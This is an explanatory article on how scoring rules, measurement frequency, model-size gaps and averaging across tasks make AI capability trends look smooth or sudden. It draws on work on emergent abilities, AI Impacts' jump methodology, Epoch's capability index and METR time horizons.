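# How measurement frequency and aggregation make AI progress look smooth or sudden

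## What counts as a jump in a capability trend

A capability trend is a measure of what AI models can do, plotted against time, model size or training compute (the amount of calculation used to build a model). Researchers, companies and governments use these trends to judge how fast AI is improving and when it might gain an ability that matters to them. Whether a trend looks smooth or sudden depends partly on the models and partly on how often analysts measure them and how they combine the results.

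The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score at the end of 2023, at 126.2, and OpenAI's o1 had the highest a year later, at 142.7. Measuring once a year would show the frontier, meaning the best publicly released model at a given date, rising about 16.5 points in one step, while measuring at every release would show six steps, none larger than 6.6 points.

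The difference matters because when a dangerous ability grows slowly, people meet weak versions of it first and have time to prepare for the strong one. If it arrives in one step, they may not have that time. The difference now matters for policy too. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on training loss and other measurements. Under the plan, as described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached a set milestone. Such limits work best if models approach them in small steps, since a single training run that carried a model past two limits at once would defeat their purpose.

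### Three measures of AI progress

ECI uses a statistical model, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), that estimates the capabilities of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks together on one scale. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. In theory, a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

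A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it does not mean the model can work alone for two hours.

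Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, where a base model is one that has finished only the first stage of training. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is the average surprise per token:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

Lower values on this measure are better. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later. Kaplan notes that models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants during that stage.

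### Level jumps, slope breaks and steep curves

People use the word "discontinuity" for three different patterns. Two of them fit into one formula. Let y be a score, t the time and T a breakpoint, the date at which the trend changes:

before T: y = a + b·t

from T on: y = a + b·t + c + d·(t − T)

The number c is a level jump, a sudden step up after which the old rate of progress may resume. The number d is a slope break, a lasting change in the rate itself. Suppose the old rate was 6 points a year. A level jump of 6 points puts the trend one year ahead of its old path and keeps it there. A slope break that doubles the rate is invisible on the day it happens, but five years later the trend is five years ahead. If a forecaster mistakes one for the other, the error grows every year.

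OpenAI's pretraining loss is a recent example of a slope break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Its two-segment line falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

A trend can also jump in level and become steeper at the same time. Epoch AI fitted one line to the frontier of reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024 and which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to the frontier of other models. In these fits, the reasoning line was already about 4.7 points above the other on the day o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, came out. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the other.

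The remaining pattern is steady exponential growth, which has no breakpoint. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about elevenfold in two years. On a linear axis, the last few months look like a sudden jump even though the growth rate is constant. Such a rise can surprise people just as a jump can, but anyone who had fitted the right curve could have predicted it.

### From model outputs to a chart

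No chart shows capability directly. Somebody builds it in six steps, and each can add a jump or remove one.

1. Scoring. A marker, human or automatic, turns each answer into a number. If only a perfect answer earns credit, scores can sit near zero while answers steadily improve, and then shoot up.
2. Averaging. An analyst combines many scores into one. A sudden gain on one task can vanish in an average over hundreds of others.
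3. Choosing units. The same results can appear as percentages, hours, index points or logarithms, and equal distances on the axis need not stand for equal difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.
4. Dating by release. Each model gets the date on which it came out, so years of work can land on a single day. The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers this as the likeliest explanation of the 2026 break in OpenAI's loss: a model of about March 2026 brought two years of research to fruition at the same time.
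5. Selecting the best. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) keeps only models whose horizon exceeds every earlier one, which makes a best-so-far series. Such a series can never fall, and it can bend because one company sped up while the others kept their old pace.
6. Fitting a line. With few points, a line that breaks and a curve that bends gradually may fit about equally well. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration, its candidates included a single straight line, a split at the arrival of reasoning models, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential.

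The choices also affect one another. For instance, long gaps between releases leave fewer data points to fit, which makes it harder to tell a slope break from a steep curve.

### How AI Impacts sizes a jump

The best-developed method for measuring the size of a jump comes from the history of technology. AI Impacts, a project founded by researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to know whether AI was likely to leap forward on its way to human-level ability. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked at how often other technologies, from bridges and explosives to chess programs, had made such leaps.

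The unit is years of progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* takes the gap between a new record and the point the old trend would have reached by then, and divides it by the old yearly rate r. This comes to the same thing as:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / r − years since the last value

In an invented example from AI Impacts, a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the jump equals 95 years of progress at that rate. Where the past trend looks exponential, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values. The old rate is the average rate of growth between the first and last points of the stretch the researcher chose as the trend, not the slope of a line of best fit.

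Because the formula subtracts the elapsed years, it gives zero when a record stands still for a century and then makes up all the missing progress at once. Long waits between releases therefore cannot produce a jump by themselves, as long as the underlying rate has held steady.

AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is worth at least ten years of progress at the past rate, and large if it is worth at least a hundred. It also checks whether the past trend was clear enough for the new point to be surprising. If the earlier data are sparse or fit no curve well, some line through them will miss the next point by decades, so a miss of that size is not surprising. A researcher judged each case by eye, and AI Impacts calls the jumps that passed "robust". Of 39 large jumps, 14 were robust.

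The Pyramid of Djoser, from about 2650 BC, is one of the jumps counted as robust by AI Impacts. By the figures that AI Impacts used, the tallest human structures took seven thousand years to go from 5 meters to 13, and then this pyramid reached 62.5. The additional 49.5 meters would have taken some 43,000 years at the old average rate, or more than 11,000 if heights had grown exponentially, so the choice of curve hardly matters here. Within about a hundred years the Egyptians had raised the record to 146.5 meters, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. AI Impacts regards the basic event as a change in the growth rate, and Djoser as only the first sign of it. It did not count the next record-holder, the Meidum pyramid, as robust, since by then it was unclear what trend to extend.

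Level jumps and slope breaks often came together. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change of rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. In superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough, a 1987 discovery raised the highest working temperature by as much as 140 years of progress at the previous rate would have. The rate of progress also rose, from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. AI Impacts describes the link between jumps and rate changes as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a level jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

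The formula does not measure slope breaks well, however, because the jump it gives depends on how often progress is measured. Suppose progress becomes k times faster right after one record. The next record, a time Δt later, will register as a jump of (k − 1) × Δt. If the rate triples and records are five years apart, the jump is ten years, enough to count as substantial. If the rate triples but a new model sets a record every three months, the jump is half a year, far below the threshold.

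The thresholds are coarse for AI. On the list AI Impacts used, the Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) of the best chess program made no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won image recognition's main competition in 2012, did not produce one in that field either, though AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results for comparison. The largest single step in ECI during 2024, o1-mini's 6.6 points, was smaller still. It was worth two years of progress at the pace of the records from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 3 points a year, but slightly less than one year at the 6 points a year of Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, which also includes some later releases.

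### What the count of jumps depends on

Out of 38 trends, AI Impacts found 20 with at least one substantial jump and 12 with at least one that was both large and robust. These counts are not a reliable estimate of how often technology jumps, because AI Impacts went looking for abrupt cases. It asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, searched for images of abrupt graphs, and offered rewards for strong examples ($50 to $500, according to the magazine Discover). It also needed cases with usable data. AI Impacts treats the share with large, robust jumps, about a third, as a loose upper bound for similar trends, but notes that it studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps.

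Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the curve chosen for the earlier trend. The SS Great Eastern, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships, the best long record available. But warship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that speeds up towards infinity at a finite date, in this case the late 1860s. The Great Eastern was 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbola, depending on the measure of size, and the warships themselves made no ten-year jump relative to it. A curve that predicts infinitely large ships is suspect, but this one described the data up to that point better than the alternatives did, and a researcher in 1855 would have had no obvious reason to reject it.

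Whether a trend shows a jump also depends on what is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, sped up short messages by the equivalent of 2,085 years of progress. But it transmitted so slowly that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, and AI Impacts notes that the cable may have been no progress at all for long messages.

Some measures include a technology only once it meets a minimum requirement, so two gradual improvements can show up as one jump. The Wright brothers' airplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner of 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds, too little to count as a jump. But airplanes lacked the range until 1919, and by then they were so much faster that the first non-stop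 flight was about four times as fast as the best liner, which put it more than a century ahead of the trend.

Converting feet to meters, or moving the two models that anchor ECI, leaves the size of a jump unchanged because the gap and the old rate scale by the same factor, but taking logarithms changes it. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that calling one model a big leap and another a small increment requires a scale on which each added unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat, and that no measure of AI capability has this property.

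Whether a year's progress counts as a jump can depend on the unit, as the two best-known measures of AI capability show. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when ECI launched. If the frontier gained exactly 5 points every year, its horizon could go from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and then 16. The last year's gain would be ordinary in ECI points, but in hours it would be a jump, putting the frontier about 2.4 years ahead of a straight line through the earlier years.

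## How pass-or-fail scoring turns steady gains into sudden ones

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues, mostly at Google, argued that some abilities of language models appear abruptly as the models get bigger. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and wrote that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores.

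"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" drew its examples from published results for several families of models. On a test of short sums with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Its score then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The score of Google's LaMDA also stayed near zero before rising sharply, at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

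GPT-3's developers misread a flat trend. Their largest model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, and they suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was to blame. Google later got above chance with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model of the same general design.

The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, but LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

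Many of these tests gave an answer either full credit or none. Wei and colleagues wrote that if a long answer has to match the target exactly, many small improvements can add up unseen and then look like emergence. On six tasks they also measured cross-entropy loss, which is pretraining loss applied to the correct answers instead of to general text. This loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They still thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer has no intermediate steps.

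### Why long answers produce steep curves

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made scoring the main explanation. Their argument starts from the finding that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, roughly as a power law:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative

The probability p that the model gives to the correct token is exp(−loss), so it rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose an answer has L tokens and earns credit only if all of them are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

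accuracy ≈ p^L

Errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation gives curves that look like the published ones. For an answer of 20 tokens it gives these values:

| Chance that each token is right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers with all 20 tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

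Cutting the number of wrong tokens from four to two raises exact-match accuracy by 11 points, but cutting it from two to one raises accuracy by 24. A score based on the middle column would show the same models improving steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues use such a score, called token edit distance, which counts the tokens one must add, delete or change to correct the answer. It is roughly L × (1 − p), so it changes linearly with p.

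Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, since the answer is a single option. The model earns credit if it gives the correct option more probability than any other. On a question with two options, raising the correct option's probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from zero to one. The Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, would barely change. But the average score over a whole test jumps only if the correct option becomes the most probable one on many questions at about the same model size.

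Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write the same argument in terms of training compute C. For a question that takes T tokens to answer, with positive constants A and α,

accuracy(C) = exp(−A × T × C^(−α))

Exact-match accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute follows a Gompertz curve, an S-curve that rises from 0% faster than it levels off near 100%. It is steepest when accuracy is about 37%. Fogelson and colleagues estimate from published scaling laws that halving the loss takes about 90 times as much compute. A model that gets 64% of tokens right on the 20-token task has an exact-match accuracy of about 0.01%. Successive 90-fold increases in compute would raise that to 1%, 11%, 33%, 57% and 76%.

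On a logarithmic axis, doubling the length of the answer moves this curve one 90-fold step to the right without changing its shape. Longer answers therefore lengthen the flat stretch that researchers see before the rise. With a one-token answer, the flat stretch covers models too weak for anyone to bother testing.

The explanation also has a gap. If halving the loss takes 90 times as much compute, going from 1% to 82% would take roughly 500 million times as much, so the rise would be gradual. But GPT-3's arithmetic score rose sharply between the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which differed in compute by only about a factor of two. The formula can reproduce a rise that steep only if the loss on arithmetic answers falls much faster than the loss on ordinary text. This does not refute Schaeffer and colleagues, who do not assume any particular rate, but it means researchers have to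 check each task to see whether the underlying improvement was smooth.

### How Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues began with GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, because outsiders could query those models. They tested them on multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers and adding pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact-match accuracy, the familiar jump appeared when the answers were four or five digits long. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size. The researchers also generated more test questions, which showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected if a model gets each token right with probability p and all L tokens right with probability p^L.

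Next they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors, which was the source of many claimed emergent abilities. To find jumps, they used an existing emergence score, which divides the total change in performance by the typical change between one model size and the next:

emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median squared step)

The emergence score is positive if the highest task score comes at a larger model size than the lowest. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most five showed signs of emergence. Multiple-choice grade and exact string match accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei compiled by hand.

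That percentage would mean less if those two metrics were also the most common in BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues avoid this problem in a further check that keeps the model and task the same and changes only the metric. They took tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grading and scored them again with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. They also point out that chance could produce some apparent jumps, since by their count about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations.

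Finally, they set out to create jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a fixed cutoff. With some cutoffs, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when a group of images counted as correct only if every image in it was classified correctly.

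The image experiments show that scoring can create a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth, but they cannot prove that every published jump arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that it did. They write that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that they are questioning the ones others had already reported.

### How small tests and missing model sizes sharpen the jump

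A test with n questions cannot record any accuracy between zero and 1/n. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. A researcher would need roughly 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

The effect is strongest on long answers. If a model improves from getting 50% of tokens right to 70%, its accuracy on 20-token answers rises from about one in a million to about eight in ten thousand, but it would probably score zero on a 100-question test both times.

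Researchers can measure very low success rates by asking the same questions many times instead of writing more questions. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, which samples answers to a question until a set number, r, have passed. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Hu and colleagues set r at 1 or 2 and allowed up to 100,000 attempts, so they could detect success rates of around one in 100,000. At that resolution, performance improved steadily with size even among small models that had seemed to fail completely.

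This makes it possible to predict larger models from smaller ones. If accuracy follows the S-curve described above, then taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line:

ln(−ln accuracy) = ln c − α × ln N

Hu and colleagues fitted this relationship separately for each question, using models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted the results of a model with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. Their other three predictions were off by about 2%, 3% and 19% of the true value. These are good forecasts, but the target model was only 1.6 times as large as the biggest one in the fit. It also passed no more than 6% of attempts on any of the tasks, so the forecasts did not cover the steep part of the curve.

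Some tasks did not follow the straight line. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, improvement sped up as models grew, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models failed even after 100,000 attempts, which left too few data points to judge the shape of the curve.

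A common explanation for emergence is that hard tasks need many steps, all of which have to succeed. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the straight line, improvement on the combined task slows down rather than speeding up. They suggest that a model may contain several internal mechanisms for solving a task, and that one that starts worse but improves faster eventually takes over. A curve built from two such mechanisms fitted the data better, though they call their test of this idea superficial.

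Repeated sampling does not help with multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options will soon be right by luck.

Gaps between model sizes can also make a gradual rise look like a sudden jump. In 2023 the GPT-3 models available to outsiders had about 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. Suppose the loss on a 20-token task halves each time the number of parameters doubles. Someone who tests a model at every doubling might see accuracy rise from 1% to 11%, 33%, 57%, 76% and 87%. Someone who tests only the first of these models and one 26 times as large would see it go from 1% to 84%.

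In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replies that such intermediate models mostly do not exist, and that the main point would stand even if they did. Performance would still be flat up to some size and then start to rise, and nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part. Wei also notes that each LaMDA model is only twice the size of the one before, so wide spacing alone can't easily explain LaMDA's jump in arithmetic. Wei answers critics who blame the logarithmic axis by pointing out that GPT-3's jump is still visible on a linear one.

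### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Wei's main reply is that exact success is often what people want. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would do little to measure whether the model can add.

This is a good argument for reporting exact-match accuracy, but it does not show whether jumps come without warning. A model may become quite suddenly useful after its wrong answers have been getting closer to right ones for a long time. Wei accepted that a smoother score would be very valuable if it could predict exact-match accuracy, but knew of no substantial evidence at the time that any could.

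Wei also disputes that smoother scores always remove the jump. On a task that involves converting between phonetic symbols and ordinary spelling, the cross-entropy loss itself has a large kink. On some other tasks, partial-credit scores rise sharply at the same model size as pass-or-fail scores.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran a more systematic test in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared them by pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and math word problems, performance stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2.

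Two results from Du and colleagues count against the idea that scoring alone explains sudden gains. Performance on MMLU still took off at about the same loss when they measured the probability of the correct option, a continuous score. RACE, a reading test with multiple-choice questions much like MMLU's, showed no flat stretch, so multiple-choice grading alone does not produce a threshold. Du and colleagues think the difficulty of the questions makes the difference.

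The Brier score gave a less clear result, because it was already improving before the loss fell below the threshold and then improved faster. Du and colleagues warn that a better Brier score does not always mean a model is better at the task. On questions with four options, a model that picks one at random with full confidence averages a Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, which is better, even though neither is better at identifying the right answer. This weakens the LaMDA test somewhat, since a smooth Brier curve may partly reflect models becoming less overconfident.

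Du and colleagues found that the performance curve changed slope at a loss of 2.2, below which performance climbed gradually instead of jumping. The exact threshold depends on how they trained their models. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), pretraining loss corresponds closely to capability only when the training data stay the same, so a threshold measured on one company's data will not carry over to another's.

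A different explanation for sudden gains is that a model's performance depends partly on luck. The random seed of a training run sets the model's starting values and the order in which it sees the data. Researchers usually train one model of each size, with one seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, from 200 different seeds at each size. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

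At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success. But the share of runs that succeeded rose gradually, apart from one abrupt change when the networks went from two layers to three. A researcher who trained one model of each size could see either a smooth trend or a sudden one, depending on the random seeds.

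Zhao and colleagues then replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous score, the highest loss on any single token in the answer, and the two groups remained. They also tested a real language model with half a billion parameters, resetting part of its last layers and training it further from 80 seeds on news articles and MMLU questions. The loss on MMLU answers again split into two clusters, while the loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster.

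If this holds for large models, a jump between two releases may partly reflect a lucky training run after an unlucky one. Nobody has tested this by training a frontier model hundreds of times. The results are also consistent with real thresholds. In the addition task, networks with fewer than three layers never learned to handle longer numbers. At three layers, some runs suddenly succeeded, but most did not until the networks were larger.

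Small models can also change abruptly in the middle of training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports that a tiny model trained to write Shakespeare one character at a time shifted suddenly towards real words, and that the loss curve did not show the shift. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single small model and one of the measures counts correctly spelled words. A word counts only if every character is right, so smooth progress on characters could look sudden, for the reason Schaeffer and colleagues gave.

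That objection does not apply to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on one token at a time. It examined ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a set of open language models with saved copies from throughout training. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability it gave to the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next, at different times for different seeds. The jump came earlier on average in larger models, and it occurred in all ten seeds at each of the two largest sizes.

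The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens it draws on when predicting the next one. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns from just after the jump into the version from just before it, the earlier version gained most of the missing ability. This is strong evidence that something inside the model really changed quickly. But the models had at most 410 million parameters and the jumps happened during training, so this result explains less directly why a finished model of one size can do something that a finished model of another size cannot.

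*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. The evidence supports this. The claim that GPT-3 learned arithmetic suddenly looks much weaker now that Schaeffer and colleagues have rescored the results, but a scoring rule cannot explain a jump in the probability of a single token accompanied by a visible change in the network.

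### Predicting jumps in advance

For people worried about dangerous abilities, being able to predict a jump matters more than knowing whether it is an artifact. The usual method is to extend the relationship between pretraining loss and task performance from small models to large ones. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably.

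Some of the other 28 were sudden jumps, but on other tasks larger models did worse, or the results were noisy or showed no trend. The pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in the number of answer options, among other things. A forecaster who finds a reliable trend in one setting therefore has to check it again in the next.

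Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, propose forecasting overall scores from separate trends for easy and hard questions, because these trends change before the overall score does. They sorted the questions in a test by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions first fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and then rose again. At first the two groups cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply when performance on the easy questions started improving again.

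Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, come closest to the predictive score that Wei asked for. They show the model a solution written by an expert, either a person or a stronger AI model, and record how well it predicts each token, rather than asking it to solve the problem itself. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the next step when given the previous ones. The resulting scores improved smoothly during training and predicted accuracy at up to 18 times as much compute, with about half the error of other methods.

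The same approach ranked 18 models on six hard reasoning benchmarks. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on ordinary loss. But no single statistic worked well everywhere, so Patel and colleagues had to combine several, and they chose the combination using known results from other benchmarks. An 18-fold range is also narrow compared with the several orders of magnitude over which GPT-3's arithmetic score stayed near zero.

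For some abilities, researchers can watch for an earlier change inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Each eventually learned induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Induction depends on an attention component that looks back at the previous token, and this component forms first. Its formation time almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned induction (rank correlation 0.977). This warning typically came 975 training steps before the model learned induction, about 15% of the run.

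Howe's method works because earlier research had established how induction develops. It applies only to abilities that researchers have identified and whose precursors they know, and so far Howe has tested it only on small models.

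## How averaging over tasks hides or creates jumps

Averaging over tasks hides sudden gains on single tasks if they come at different times, but the average jumps if they come together. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, each with a threshold of training compute below which models always fail and above which they always succeed. In a spread version, the thresholds are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale across two orders of magnitude, from 1 to 100 units of compute. In a bunched version, they all lie within a fifth of one order of magnitude, between about 8 and 13 units.

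| Training compute | Score with spread thresholds | Score with bunched thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 15% | 0% |
| 4 | 30% | 0% |
| 8 | 45% | 0% |
| 16 | 60% | 100% |
| 32 | 75% | 100% |
| 64 | 90% | 100% |
| 128 | 100% | 100% |

Models learn each task equally abruptly in both versions of the benchmark. When the compute thresholds for learning the tasks are spread out, each doubling of compute adds about 15 points and no task adds more than one, so the chart doesn't show that models learned each task suddenly. When the thresholds are bunched together, the score goes from zero to full marks in a single doubling. Testing only the models at 1 and 128 units would show the same leap on both benchmarks.

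Thresholds cluster when tasks all require a skill that models lack. If every question requires reading a chart, and models can already do the rest of the work, then all the questions become solvable at about the time models learn to read charts.

### Why many small jumps can give a smooth loss curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used the same idea to explain why pretraining loss falls so smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, called quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. Some skills help with many predictions and others with very few. The share of predictions that depend on the k-th most common skill follows a power law:

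p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1), where α is positive

Models learn the most common skills first. A prediction has an average loss of b if the model lacks the relevant skill and a lower loss, a, if it has it. After a model has learned n skills, the only loss above the minimum comes from predictions that need the rest:

loss(n) − a = (b − a) × Σ p(k) over all k > n

Replacing the sum with an integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity gives n^−α / α, so

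loss(n) − a ∝ n^−α

If each skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and the loss above the minimum falls as N^−α. Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs to see a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it. A dataset of D examples contains about D × p(n) examples of skill n. Setting that equal to the required number gives n ∝ D^(1/(α+1)), so the loss above the minimum falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

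The individual jumps are far too small to see. When a model has learned n skills, learning one more removes about α/n of its remaining loss, meaning the loss above the minimum. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 for a set of real language models. At that value, learning one more skill would cut the remaining loss of a model with 1,000 skills by less than 0.01%, and doubling its number of skills would cut it by about 6%.

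The first test of the theory used an artificial dataset of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, a network must determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contain an odd or an even number of ones, and extra bits indicate which puzzle to solve. Puzzle frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. On each puzzle, a small network's loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly, at roughly the predicted rates.

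The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills at once. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because the theory can then explain a sudden drop by one skill and a gradual decline by many. They had only one training run per size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise. They also tried to identify the skills by grouping tokens that seemed to use the same parts of the smallest model. The group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 implied by the theory, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

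Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that their theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the theory to explain why the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text is available: repeating the same text does not supply new rare skills.

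As in the example of the 100 tasks, the theory implies that benchmark scores rise gradually if the benchmark requires skills that models learn at very different stages, and jump if it depends on one skill or on several that models learn at about the same stage.

### Abrupt learning during training

Researchers can test this by measuring the loss on each task separately. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 tasks similar to Michaud's puzzles, some more frequent than others. The loss on each task collapsed at its own time, usually earlier for the more frequent tasks. The fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the fall in the loss on the median task.

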